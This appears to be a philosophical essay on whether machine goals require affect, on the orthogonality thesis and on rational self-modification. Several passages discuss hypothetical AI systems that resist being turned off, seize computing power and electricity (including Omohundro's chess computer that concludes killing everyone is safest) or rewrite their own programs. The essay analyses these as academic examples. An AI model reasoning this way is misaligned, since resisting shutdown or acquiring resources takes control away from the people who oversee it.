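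The gambling task is limited as evidence about what grounds a goal, mainly because the patients had goals throughout. They sweated after wins and losses as the healthy players did, and after a loss they moved away from a bad deck, although they returned to it sooner than healthy players. They lacked a warning before the choice. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether affect helps people choose means that suit their ends. It cannot show what would happen to someone's ends if all affect disappeared.

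### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has come closer to separating motivation from pleasure. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, so an experimenter can estimate how much it likes a taste without watching whether it seeks the food. In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine supply to certain parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food. But they still licked their lips as much as before when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

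Animals can also "want" a reward more without "liking" it more. In 2003 a team that included Berridge studied mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it. Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because he thinks either can occur without conscious feeling.

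These results count against the idea that a goal is whatever an animal enjoys or expects to enjoy. The rats still enjoyed sugar but did not pursue it, and the mice pursued it harder without enjoying it more. The results don't show that an animal could pursue things without any affect. The mice still liked sugar, and someone who thinks that goals depend on affect can classify Berridge's "wanting" as an affective state. They would then have to explain what makes it affective, since it need not be pleasant or conscious. If they answer that it drives pursuit, their position is close to the view that a motive is whatever drives pursuit.

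### Machines with something to lose

Perhaps the arm lacks goals because it has no needs. Heylighen's doubts about language models, which do not maintain themselves, fit this explanation. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots whose bodies must stay within a narrow range of conditions to keep working. Soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors would give such a robot a detailed record of its own state. It could then judge events by their effect on its survival, and Man and Damasio hoped this would give it something like feelings and a motivation of its own.

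Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had shown in 2014 how such needs could supply a reward. Their agent has a set point for each bodily quantity, and its reward for a step is the amount by which the step brings its body closer to those set points. In a simple version, the distance D adds up the squared deviations:

D(h) = Σ (hᵢ* − hᵢ)²

r = D(before) − D(after)

Here hᵢ is the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point. Suppose a robot's only bodily quantity is battery charge, with a set point of 80 per cent, and each visit to the charger adds 20 percentage points. At 40 per cent the distance is 40² = 1,600, and after a visit it is 20² = 400, so the reward is 1,200. The next visit takes the robot from 60 to 80 per cent, for a reward of 400. A third takes it to 100 per cent, past the set point, for a reward of −400. The reward for the same amount of electricity thus depends on how depleted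 the robot is, much as the value of food depends on hunger.

This reward is also hard to cheat. If the engineer paid the robot a fixed amount per unit of charge, it could earn more by draining its battery and filling it again. With the set-point reward, draining the battery from 80 to 40 costs 1,600, and refilling it earns only the same 1,600 back. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ for each step, its total comes to:

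D(h₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(h₁) + γ D(h₂) + γ² D(h₃) + …]

The agent cannot change its starting distance D(h₀), so it maximises its reward by keeping all later distances small, which is the same task as keeping its body stable.

But an engineer chose the number 80, just as she chose the photograph of the rack. If she had typed 0, the robot would have earned reward by draining its battery. The formula makes the robot pursue its set points, and whether these match its needs depends on facts about the battery. Even when they do match, it is not obvious that needing something amounts to caring about it. A tomato plant needs water, for example, but it doesn't obviously care about getting it. McShea's logical being doesn't care that the bear is about to destroy its body. Bodily need and feeling are therefore separate candidates for what makes things matter, and someone who relies on need alone has to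 explain why an agent's own destruction is bad for it if it feels nothing.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, try to connect feeling with bodily need. They are developing an agent that must satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive" in a very simple virtual world. It works by active inference, a method in which an agent has a built-in distribution over the states it prefers, predicts where each course of action would lead, and chooses actions to reach those states and reduce its uncertainty. At each moment the agent decides which need is most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities around it, and adjusts its behaviour according to how confident it is that its current course will meet that need.

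The agent does not simply add its needs together. An animal in a burning building that scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation does not have a "total need" of 16 out of 20, because it would still suffocate if it only avoided the flames. Solms and colleagues argue that a state like the agent's is good or bad from the agent's own point of view, differs in kind from one need to another, and stands out only when it is urgent. In their opinion, a feeling is a state with these properties. They conclude that the agent has "endogenous goals", which come from within, whereas a language model's mistakes have no consequences for its survival.

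Solms and colleagues take the phrase from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks most current "agentic AI" lacks such goals. They report that Seth accepts that physically embodied robots with real energy and repair requirements could count as artificially alive and could have artificial consciousness. This may not cover their own agent, whose body is a set of variables in a simulator. When it "dies", the researchers can restart the program, and it runs the same way every time.

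Solms and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. Zebrafish return to places where they have received cocaine, which has no nutritional value, and many researchers infer that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place where the signals that a need is about to be met are no longer reliable. They have not reported running this test, and they do not think passing it would settle much, because an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could also pass. The case for feeling depends instead on the agent's mechanism, and so on the assumption that any system with the right functional organisation feels. Someone who rejects that assumption can still agree that the agent balances several goals, as Sloman's robot does.

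### Theories that put goals before affect

If affect depends on goals, it cannot be the source of an agent's goals. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that pleasure and the urge to act are only typical effects of desire. On his theory, to desire an outcome is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, and a reward is whatever produces a certain kind of learning signal. In humans, dopamine-releasing neurons carry this signal. Pleasure comes later and represents one's desires as being satisfied better than expected. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that such a reward-based theory makes it much less strange to attribute desires to machines.

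The theory's conditions are still quite strict. The arm with the photograph uses no reward signal, so it has no desires on Schroeder's account, however well it plans. An arm trained by reward may not qualify either, if the reward comes from an outside program and doesn't depend on how the arm represents its situation. The robot with the battery comes closer, even if it feels no hunger, because its own reading of its charge determines its reward and its reward changes what it learns.

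Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, program a psychological theory that also starts with goals. At each moment their agent compares its situation with a target and looks for an action that might reach it. Its affect is the sum of what these two steps produce. Until it reaches the target:

A = −v × D + p × v

Here v is the goal's value, D is the distance from the target, and p is the probability that the best available action will reach the target. At the target, A equals v.

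In one of Hilpert and colleagues' simulations, the agent plays a dice game and wants a six. The goal's value is 1 and the distance is 5, so the agent's affect starts at −5. When it can throw, the one-in-six probability of success raises its affect to −4.83. A six takes it to 1, and any other number returns it to −5. In a second task, the agent walks down a corridor where each step has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it into a trap. When it is one step and one unit of distance from the end, its affect is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The trap counts as 8 units away, so falling in at that point lowers its affect to −8. The simulations produce this pattern of rising hope and sudden disappointment without a separate emotion module.

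In this model an agent with no goals would have no affect, because affect is computed from a target and its value. The simulations cannot establish that real affect works this way, and Hilpert and colleagues present them as predictions for later comparison with people. Someone who thinks goals depend on feeling could also ask why the agent values a six at all, since the experimenters simply set v to 1. In a person, the value of a goal might come from earlier pleasures and pains, in which case affect would help determine that value as well as result from it.

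In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined beings with goals but no affect. His Vulcans, an extreme version of Spock, consciously see, hear and think, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. They may still want to advance science or help those around them. Chalmers argued that a being can matter morally without affect, since it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan for a trivial benefit. If Vulcans are possible, affect is not necessary for having goals.

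Chalmers's Vulcan example persuades only those who already find it coherent. McShea would say that a creature with no affect would be like his logical being in the woods, and that Chalmers has just added goals to the description. But it is hard to find a contradiction in the example. The philosopher Colin McGinn treats the usefulness of emotion as a biological puzzle, because he thinks one could build an excellent survival machine from belief and desire alone. The Vulcans are a limited model for machines because they are conscious. They could show that goals don't require pleasure or pain, but not that a system with no experience can have goals.

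### Evidence that would tell the two claims apart

Goals might require affect, or affect might be only one way to have them. Finding affect in every animal that pursues goals would fit both claims. To support the first, researchers would need to remove affect while leaving memory, planning and the ability to start an action intact, and find that the animal or person no longer pursued anything.

In 1984 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage deep in the brain who did almost nothing unless someone prompted them, but could then perform complicated tasks. They resemble Kai more than any of Damasio's patients do. Their emotions were also blunted, but Sloman's warning applies again, because the damage may have hit a mechanism that both emotion and spontaneous action depend on. A patient who lost affect just as completely but still pursued projects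 unprompted would count heavily against the stronger claim.

The weaker claim needs only one clear case, since, as Sloman notes, a single example proves that something can occur. The case would be a system without affect, by a standard agreed in advance, that still keeps several goals, ranks them, postpones one for another and finds new ways to achieve them in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers could look for one by building a second version of Solms and colleagues' agent, with the same three needs but a fixed rule for ranking them instead of the confidence-based mechanism that supposedly amounts to feeling. They could then test both agents in worlds new to them. If the second did as well as the first, its goals would not depend on that mechanism. If it did worse, the mechanism would be useful for pursuing goals, but the researchers still would not know whether the first agent felt anything.

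A defender of the stronger claim could reply that the second agent has no real goals, whatever it does, because nothing matters to it. If she would say this of any mechanism without feeling, however it behaved, then no experiment can count against her, and she has made feeling part of what she means by "goal". That meaning may suit someone who wants to know whether a machine can be harmed, but it doesn't help an engineer predict where the arm will put the next cup.

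## Goals as answerable to reason

Someone who craves sugar can still decide that she should not satisfy the craving. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational artificial agent could likewise judge that its terminal goal was not worth pursuing and take up another.

This view holds that the question of justification has an answer and that the answer would change what the agent does. Most of the arguments about the view concern the second claim.

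### Totschnig on revising a final goal

Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own actions on the road. Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher, points out that his field usually uses the word in a stronger sense. Following Kant, philosophers call an agent autonomous if it gives itself a law, as a person does when she decides to devote her life to knowledge or justice. Totschnig argues that a machine could be autonomous in this sense too.

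Totschnig's opponents, who include Bostrom and Yudkowsky, reason that an agent judges every action by its present final goal, and that changing this goal would make it harder to achieve. They accept that people reorient their lives, as when an activist gives up her cause for her family, but they attribute this to the messiness of human minds, which mostly have no single final goal. Totschnig grants that this is sometimes the right explanation, but he objects to their argument's assumption that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world.

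He thinks beliefs affect what a goal means, since an agent told to make paperclips has to decide what counts as one. They also affect whether the agent considers the goal valid. His argument for this has four steps:

- A machine with human-level general intelligence would understand the world in general, including its own construction and history.
- It would therefore understand what goals are.
- A goal has force only if it furthers some value or principle, and is otherwise irrelevant.
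- The machine would therefore adopt only a goal that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

The goal the machine would adopt depends on where values come from, which philosophers have not settled. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, the machine's own faculty of reason, its evolution, and its will. He expects the machine to change its original goal whichever source is correct. If he is right, we need not fear a paperclip maximiser, but we also cannot hope for a superhuman servant that stays under our control.

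The third step uses "goal" to mean a claim that something is worth doing, and such a claim needs support. But "goal" can also mean whatever guides a planner. Suppose an engineer gives the robot arm's world model a library of philosophy and a full account of how the arm works. The model might then contain the information that a disk fault determined which photograph the arm uses as its target, and that nobody values having the cup in the rack. The planner would still search for movements that bring the scene closer to the photograph, because nothing connects the new information to the target.

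The engineer could connect the arm's goals to its beliefs about value by adding a program that deletes any target the model classifies as worthless. This possibility supports Totschnig's opening claim that nobody can rule out a machine that chooses its own final goal, but not his later claim that "we can be sure" a general AI will not pursue just any goal we give it.

It is also unclear where the search for support would stop. If a goal needs a value to support it, one can ask what supports the value. On the view that values come from the agent's own will, a machine that wants paperclips could justify its goal by saying that it wants them, and it is hard to see why it would then change that goal.

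The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen reach a similar conclusion by appealing to freedom. In an interview with Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, they argue that we cannot align an artificial general intelligence's values with our own, because creating one means giving it the intellectual capacity that freedom requires, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. This is plausible if general intelligence includes everything the human intellect can do, since people do sometimes reject the values they grew up with. But an agent that is free to reject its values may keep them, or may reject them without finding anything wrong with them. For example, a man from a military family treats his family's goal as answerable to reason if he refuses to enlist because he has concluded that war is wrong, but not if he simply chooses a different life.

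### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise concerns general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal the system already has. If the meaning changes in this way, the conclusion does not follow.

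Suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Game-playing programs beat every human at chess and Go, but they endanger nobody because they have information only about the game. Müller and Cannon discuss a chess computer, imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might even conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to get them. To reach that conclusion, it has to consider its wider situation, not only chess moves. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this could not also consider whether chess matters.

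Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds, so a system with far greater general intelligence would presumably be able to do so too. The orthogonality thesis would then need new arguments.

Müller and Cannon use a massively improved version of AlphaGo to illustrate the problem. Those who fear such a system suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but could not think that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

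But there is a reason to draw it there. A planner that aims to win at Go looks for facts that affect its chance of winning, and being turned off is one of them. The importance of other things affects its chances only indirectly. For example, an opponent might abandon the match because her child is ill. To predict this, the planner would have to understand that she thinks some things matter more than Go. It could understand this and still rank outcomes only by whether it wins.

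Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This shows flexible intelligence, but she revises only instrumental goals, and winning the war stays fixed. She could also ask whether the war is worth winning, but she can move her troops well without asking that.

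An intelligent agent might keep its goal because it cannot reflect on that goal, because it can but never does, because it reflects and finds no reason to change, or because it revises the goal but does not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon object that all four explanations conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This fact refutes the claim that no intelligent agent ever does so, but it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which agents are possible. Their objection is stronger against someone who assumes without argument that a machine with humanlike general intelligence would keep whatever goal it started with.

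A machine that revised its goals on ethical grounds would not necessarily be good for us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though acting on them might not harm anyone.

### Understanding ethics without being moved by it

A machine might agree that its goal was wrong and pursue it anyway. People do something similar when they know what they ought to do but cannot bring themselves to do it, which philosophers call weakness of will. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, but Hume denied this.

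Müller and Cannon raise three doubts about this reply. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligence could exist without motivation, and whether an unmotivated one would be dangerous. The last two doubts don't apply to the paperclip maximiser, because it has a very strong motive and lacks only a moral one.

Whether insight is possible without moral motivation depends on what "insight" means. It can mean knowing what people judge to be right and wrong, and why. A successful swindler knows a good deal about this. A machine could know far more, enough to predict a jury's verdict in almost any case, without caring about the defendant or the victim. But "insight" can also mean judging for oneself that something is wrong. Some philosophers hold that nobody sincerely makes this judgement without some motive to act on it. If they are right, a machine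 with no motive to change its goal has not judged that goal to be wrong, though it can still predict what people will do and plan accordingly.

The philosopher Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that intelligence and moral thinking are connected in people. If he is right, the two may depend on common mechanisms in the human brain, and a machine copied from a human brain might inherit the connection. But Sloman's warning about shared mechanisms applies here too.

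### Constitutivism

Constitutivists try to show that no agent could remain unmoved in this way, because being an agent commits one to certain norms. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) compares agency to chess. Someone who systematically ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, and the rules bind only people who have a good enough reason to play. Constitutivists hold that agency also has rules one must follow to count as an agent, but that these bind us whatever we want, because we cannot help being agents.

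The idea is attractive because it promises to stop a regress. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that we can ask of any norm why we should follow it, and that we seem able to answer only by appealing to another norm. If a norm came from the nature of action, there would be no further norm to look for. Hume thought a similar regress of ends stopped at a sentiment, whereas constitutivists think this one stops at the nature of action.

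The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that action is self-constitution. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement counts as my action only if I as a whole produced it, rather than some urge in me. By acting on a principle, I make myself into a unified agent and so can be the author of my actions. Korsgaard argues that only the principles of practical reason can unify an agent in this way, and that these include moral principles as well as the rule that one should take the means to one's ends.

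David Velleman, another American philosopher, thinks that action aims at being intelligible to the agent. A man who walks into the kitchen and forgets why he came will usually stop until he remembers. Velleman thinks he stops because he can no longer make sense of what he is doing. On this view, a reason for doing something is whatever would make sense of doing it.

Velleman's aim would not constrain a paperclip maximiser much, because making paperclips is perfectly intelligible for a machine that knows it wants them. Korsgaard's account would constrain the machine much more, but it is less clear that the machine meets her conditions for being an agent. Any constitutivist who wants to draw conclusions about machines faces this trade-off. If "agent" covers everything that plans, the norms of agency will probably be too weak to rule out many goals, but if agency requires enough for morality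 to follow, a machine might plan very well without being an agent. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is not optional in the way chess is, and leaves aside whether substantive norms follow from agency.

### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argued that constitutivism fails even if its account of agency is correct. Silverstein explains the objection with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct chess move, but she should get out. The rules of chess therefore don't determine what she should do unless she has a reason to play. Enoch thought that the norms of agency likewise have no authority over anyone who lacks a reason to be an agent, and that those norms cannot supply this reason.

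He imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim agents must have. If Korsgaard tells it that only beings who constitute themselves can act, it replies that it doesn't care about acting and is "perfectly happy" to perform "shmactions".

Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, anyone who plays chess, or takes part in any other such activity, is also exercising agency. Second, a player can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether it is worthwhile, because only agents can consider reasons. A shmagent that argues its case is therefore already exercising the agency it claims not to care about. If it only recites the words of an argument without reasoning, it poses no challenge to constitutivism.

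Enoch suggests that the shmagent might take part under protest, like someone who plays chess half-heartedly. Ferrero replies that a person who only pretends to play chess is still acting intentionally, so someone pretending to be an agent would already be exercising agency.

Silverstein agrees with much of this but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, since anyone can escape agency by falling asleep. He can leave agency deliberately even though doing so requires an action, just as he can leave his office even though he must do something in it to get out. An agent who asks whether to be an agent is therefore raising an ordinary practical question, and the answer is sometimes no, as it may be for a soldier deciding whether to jump on a grenade to save his comrades. A being outside agency does no practical reasoning, so it isn't asking for reasons.

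According to Silverstein, Enoch (2011) suggested in *Shmagency revisited* that a norm of agency would undermine itself if it ever advised an agent to stop being one. Silverstein sees no problem with this, since good practical reasoning often recommends going to sleep. Leffler thinks the reply that the shmagent defeats itself can be defended, but that newer versions of the objection still threaten constitutivism.

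This reply does not help much with a dangerous machine. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings completely indifferent to the standards of agency, and says only that they cannot raise a philosophical challenge. A paperclip maximiser that plans well would be dangerous even if it could not raise one.

Ferrero doubts that such beings would behave like agents for long, except in extraordinary circumstances. If the same were true of machines, it would be a serious problem for the orthogonality thesis. But engineers can deliberately make machines behave like agents. They build planners to find effective means, and they train language models to continue human writing, much of which consists of people giving reasons. Neither process has to produce a system committed to the norms Korsgaard describes.

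### Whether reasons would move every intelligent system

Bostrom gives three reasons to think the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume's view is false, but they work better against some of these opponents than others.

Even if a moral belief always supplies some motivation, a stronger desire can override it. Suppose a machine comes to believe that it ought to stop making paperclips. If this belief gives it a motive of strength 3 and its desire for paperclips has a strength of 100, it will go on making them. This is a weaker objection to Totschnig's view, because he expects the machine to drop the goal altogether instead of weighing it against the new belief.

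Müller and Cannon would dispute that an agent could become extremely intelligent without forming beliefs that motivate by themselves. They would object to Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, since a system that understands the world well enough to be dangerous would have to understand ethical reflection. Bostrom chose the definition to predict what different systems would do, and a system that falls short of a philosopher's standard of rationality may still be very powerful. A machine could also understand ethical reflection as something people do, much as a historian can understand a religion she does not share.

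Constitutivists might deny that a system too alien to have beliefs or desires was an agent, but this would not change what it did. Bostrom's suggestion that such a system is possible, however, supports the orthogonality thesis only if someone could build one to pursue any given goal. Armstrong's example of AIXI comes close, since Müller and Cannon agree that it cannot revise its reward function, but AIXI exists only in theory.

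These replies make it much harder to refute the orthogonality thesis by refuting Hume, but they do not show that the machines people build will never change their goals in response to reasons. Whether a particular machine would do so depends on whether anything in it connects its judgements about value to the goal that guides its planning.

Whether reasons can motivate an agent is a separate question from whether there are true reasons. A smoker may have a good reason to stop even if nothing anyone tells him makes him want to. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and Ferrero notes that a shmagent could accept that moral norms bind everyone and deny only that they get their authority from agency. So one can consistently think that making paperclips is objectively worthless and that a superintelligent machine might do it forever.

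One can also consistently hold that there are no such reasons and that all intelligent machines will still end up with similar goals, perhaps because companies train them in similar ways. Agreement among machines would therefore not show that their shared goal was justified. If a machine could explain as well as any philosopher why its goal was worthless but kept pursuing it, it would be a counterexample to the claim that reasons move every intelligent system, though its explanation might still be correct.

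## Why an agent without feelings would follow rational procedures

A machine that ignores every argument against making paperclips still has to reason well to make many of them. It has to draw inferences, gather evidence and choose means that work. Feelings such as curiosity or the fear of a mistake often prompt people to do these things, and Damasio's studies of patients suggest that emotion helps people choose well. It may therefore seem puzzling that an agent without feelings would reason properly.

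Why an agent without feelings would follow a rational procedure depends on how the agent relates to it. The agent may simply run the procedure, as a pocket calculator carries digits when it adds. It may value the procedure as a means, like a shopkeeper who checks her sums because mistakes cost her money. Or it may value the procedure for itself, like someone who does sums for fun, though an agent can be excellent at arithmetic without this.

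### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice in Wonderland* and a mathematician, showed in 1895 that nobody can reason by accepting statements alone. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise considers a step from Euclid:

- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third line.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

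The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles then adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts D too. Achilles says that logic now forces the Tortoise to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as premise E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached step 1,001.

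*Created Already in Motion* argues that, to get to Z, the Tortoise's mind needs a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever it believes both X and "if X, then Y". Yudkowsky calls such a process a dynamic. The mind has to carry it out, and no statement stored in the mind can replace it. A rock has no such process, so nobody can argue it into a conclusion, however many premises they supply. A mind must therefore already have such a process when it is created.

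Action also requires a dynamic, meaning a process that the mind runs. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes that pulling a toddler off train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind will do nothing unless it also has a process that carries out actions it believes are fuzzle. Adding the belief that carrying out such actions is fuzzle would not help. Proving to the mind that minds with this process are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if the mind already replaces its own code with any code it believes is more fuzzle.

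The robot arm's planner shows the same thing. If an engineer deletes the instruction that selects a movement and adds to the world model the sentence "the arm should make the movement whose result is closest to the photograph", the arm will stay still. If she then restores the instruction and deletes the sentence, the arm will move again.

The Tortoise could try to restart the regress by asking what makes the arm follow the instruction. The computer's circuits make it do so, just as gravity makes a stone fall. The arm does not first have to accept that it should obey its instructions, so it needs no feeling to persuade it.

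An agent can follow a procedure without having feelings, but that doesn't explain why the procedure would be a good one. A computer can just as easily run a program that reasons badly. Given "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet," the program might conclude that it rained, although someone may have washed the street. An engineer or a training process might have installed a better rule. An agent that can predict the results of its own thinking may also find a reason to prefer a better rule.

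### Looking in the box

Suppose a paperclip maximiser may keep one of two closed boxes. One holds 10 paperclips and the other is empty, and the agent thinks each box is equally likely to be the full one. If it chooses now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 paperclips. It can instead give up one paperclip to look inside both boxes first. It will then choose the full box and end up with 10 − 1 = 9. The agent looks first because 9 is more than 5.

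Nothing in this calculation represents curiosity. If the agent were already 95 per cent sure that the left box was full, it would take that box without looking, because it could expect 9.5 paperclips by doing so. An agent that valued looking for itself might behave differently. If it valued the discovery as much as one paperclip, looking would score 9 + 1 = 10, so it would look even though it would then expect 9 paperclips instead of 9.5.

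The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. He showed that for an agent that maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing at once. Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse, which Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer asked why an estimate of the horse's chance of winning based on the jockey and much else should be a better guide than one based on the jockey alone. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

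The proof rests on one inequality:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

Here g(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation has result k. The left side is the expected utility of observing first and then picking the best act for each result, and the right side is the expected utility of picking the best single act without observing. In the two-box example, taking the left box contributes 5 from the cases in which a look would show that the left box is full, and 0 from the others. Taking the right box contributes 0 from the first set of cases and 5 from the others. The left side is therefore 5 + 5 = 10 and the right side is 5, so the agent should trade up to 5 paperclips for a look. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result, because observing could not then improve the choice.

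Skyrms describes the theorem's other assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must not spoil the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will learn properly from the result and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to want the observation. Neither does a compulsive loser who will learn the truth and then choose the worst option.

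Skyrms points out that even when evidence is free, an agent should not adopt the policy of always gathering more before it acts. If there were always more to gather, the agent would never act.

### Curiosity as a feeling

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, that a very intelligent machine would not need curiosity as people feel it. They accept that a machine with no tendency to investigate would miss facts it needed, but say a machine could investigate because it estimates that the information would be useful. The chess program Stockfish already plays better than any person without looking forward to a win.

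One objection is that people often cannot estimate in advance the benefit of investigating something. Someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of pure curiosity might find buried treasure that no calculation would have led her to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can think of such cases only because we know that investigating odd things is sometimes useful. A machine could learn this from past cases and adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom but investigating discoloured dirt only when digging takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as it saw what worked.

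This reply shows that felt curiosity is unnecessary, but not that real machines will do without something like it. Estimating the value of information takes computation, so a designer might instead give a limited machine a small reward for novelty. Singh, Lewis and Barto's work with simulated animals also gives some reason to treat means as ends, since a learner with little experience may do better if drinking is rewarding in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such cases, and say that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They think a superintelligence would most likely calculate the value of information rather than rely on curiosity, which could distract it with useless puzzles.

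### Omohundro on wanting to be rational

An agent can apply the same reasoning to its own design. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will try to make itself more rational, whatever its goal. A chess robot that improves its algorithms will play better in every later game, so the improvement serves its goal of winning.

Omohundro's simplest example of irrationality is a cyclic preference, like the one that made the robot arm waste its battery. Competitors who notice such a weakness can exploit it, so economic competition and natural selection tend to remove weaknesses, but only those that someone is currently exploiting. He thinks a machine able to examine its own structure would also look for possible weaknesses, and would have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

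An agent should repair a flaw only if the repair gains more than it uses up. If a paperclip maximiser would lose 3 paperclips over its lifetime to a flaw, but finding and repairing the flaw would take computing time that could otherwise produce 10, it should leave the flaw alone. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, also objects that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser, since real agents can be only approximately rational. Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences are another reason for doubt, because they can avoid exploitation without becoming utility maximisers.

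Within limits, Omohundro's argument still gives a good answer to why an agent without feelings would follow rational procedures. If an agent chooses actions by their results and can predict the results of changing itself, its goal gives it a reason to repair faults in its reasoning that hinder that goal, even if it feels no shame about them. The argument does not apply to the robot arm, because its planner evaluates only movements, not changes to the planner.

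### An agent that rejects its own procedure

An agent that values its procedure only as a means may also find a reason to stop using it. The best-studied case involves causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, and a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

An agent is offered two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

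| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By the time the agent chooses, its choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Taking both gets $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so a causal decision theorist takes both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), such an agent can expect:

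0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent that reliably takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Suppose the causal decision theorist learns on Monday that it will face this problem on Friday, and that the predictor will study its program on Wednesday. If it rewrites its program on Monday so that it will take only the opaque box, the change will cause the predictor to expect this and probably to put in the million. By the agent's own standard, rewriting is worth $979,000 more than not rewriting. If the agent first hears of the problem on Thursday, rewriting can no longer affect the prediction, and the agent will still take both boxes.

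According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the agent would rewrite itself to choose, from Monday onwards, whatever would have been best given the causal relations as they stood on Monday. It would do well in every problem of this kind that began after the rewriting. But if another predictor had studied its program on Sunday, it would still take both of that predictor's boxes.

Whether this counts against causal decision theory is disputed. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, so a theory that gives its followers reason to abandon it is a poor candidate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so, but he says that this turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. A defender of causal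 decision theory can therefore say that the agent was rational to rewrite itself on Monday, and that any agent that still had a decision to make on Friday would be rational to take both boxes.

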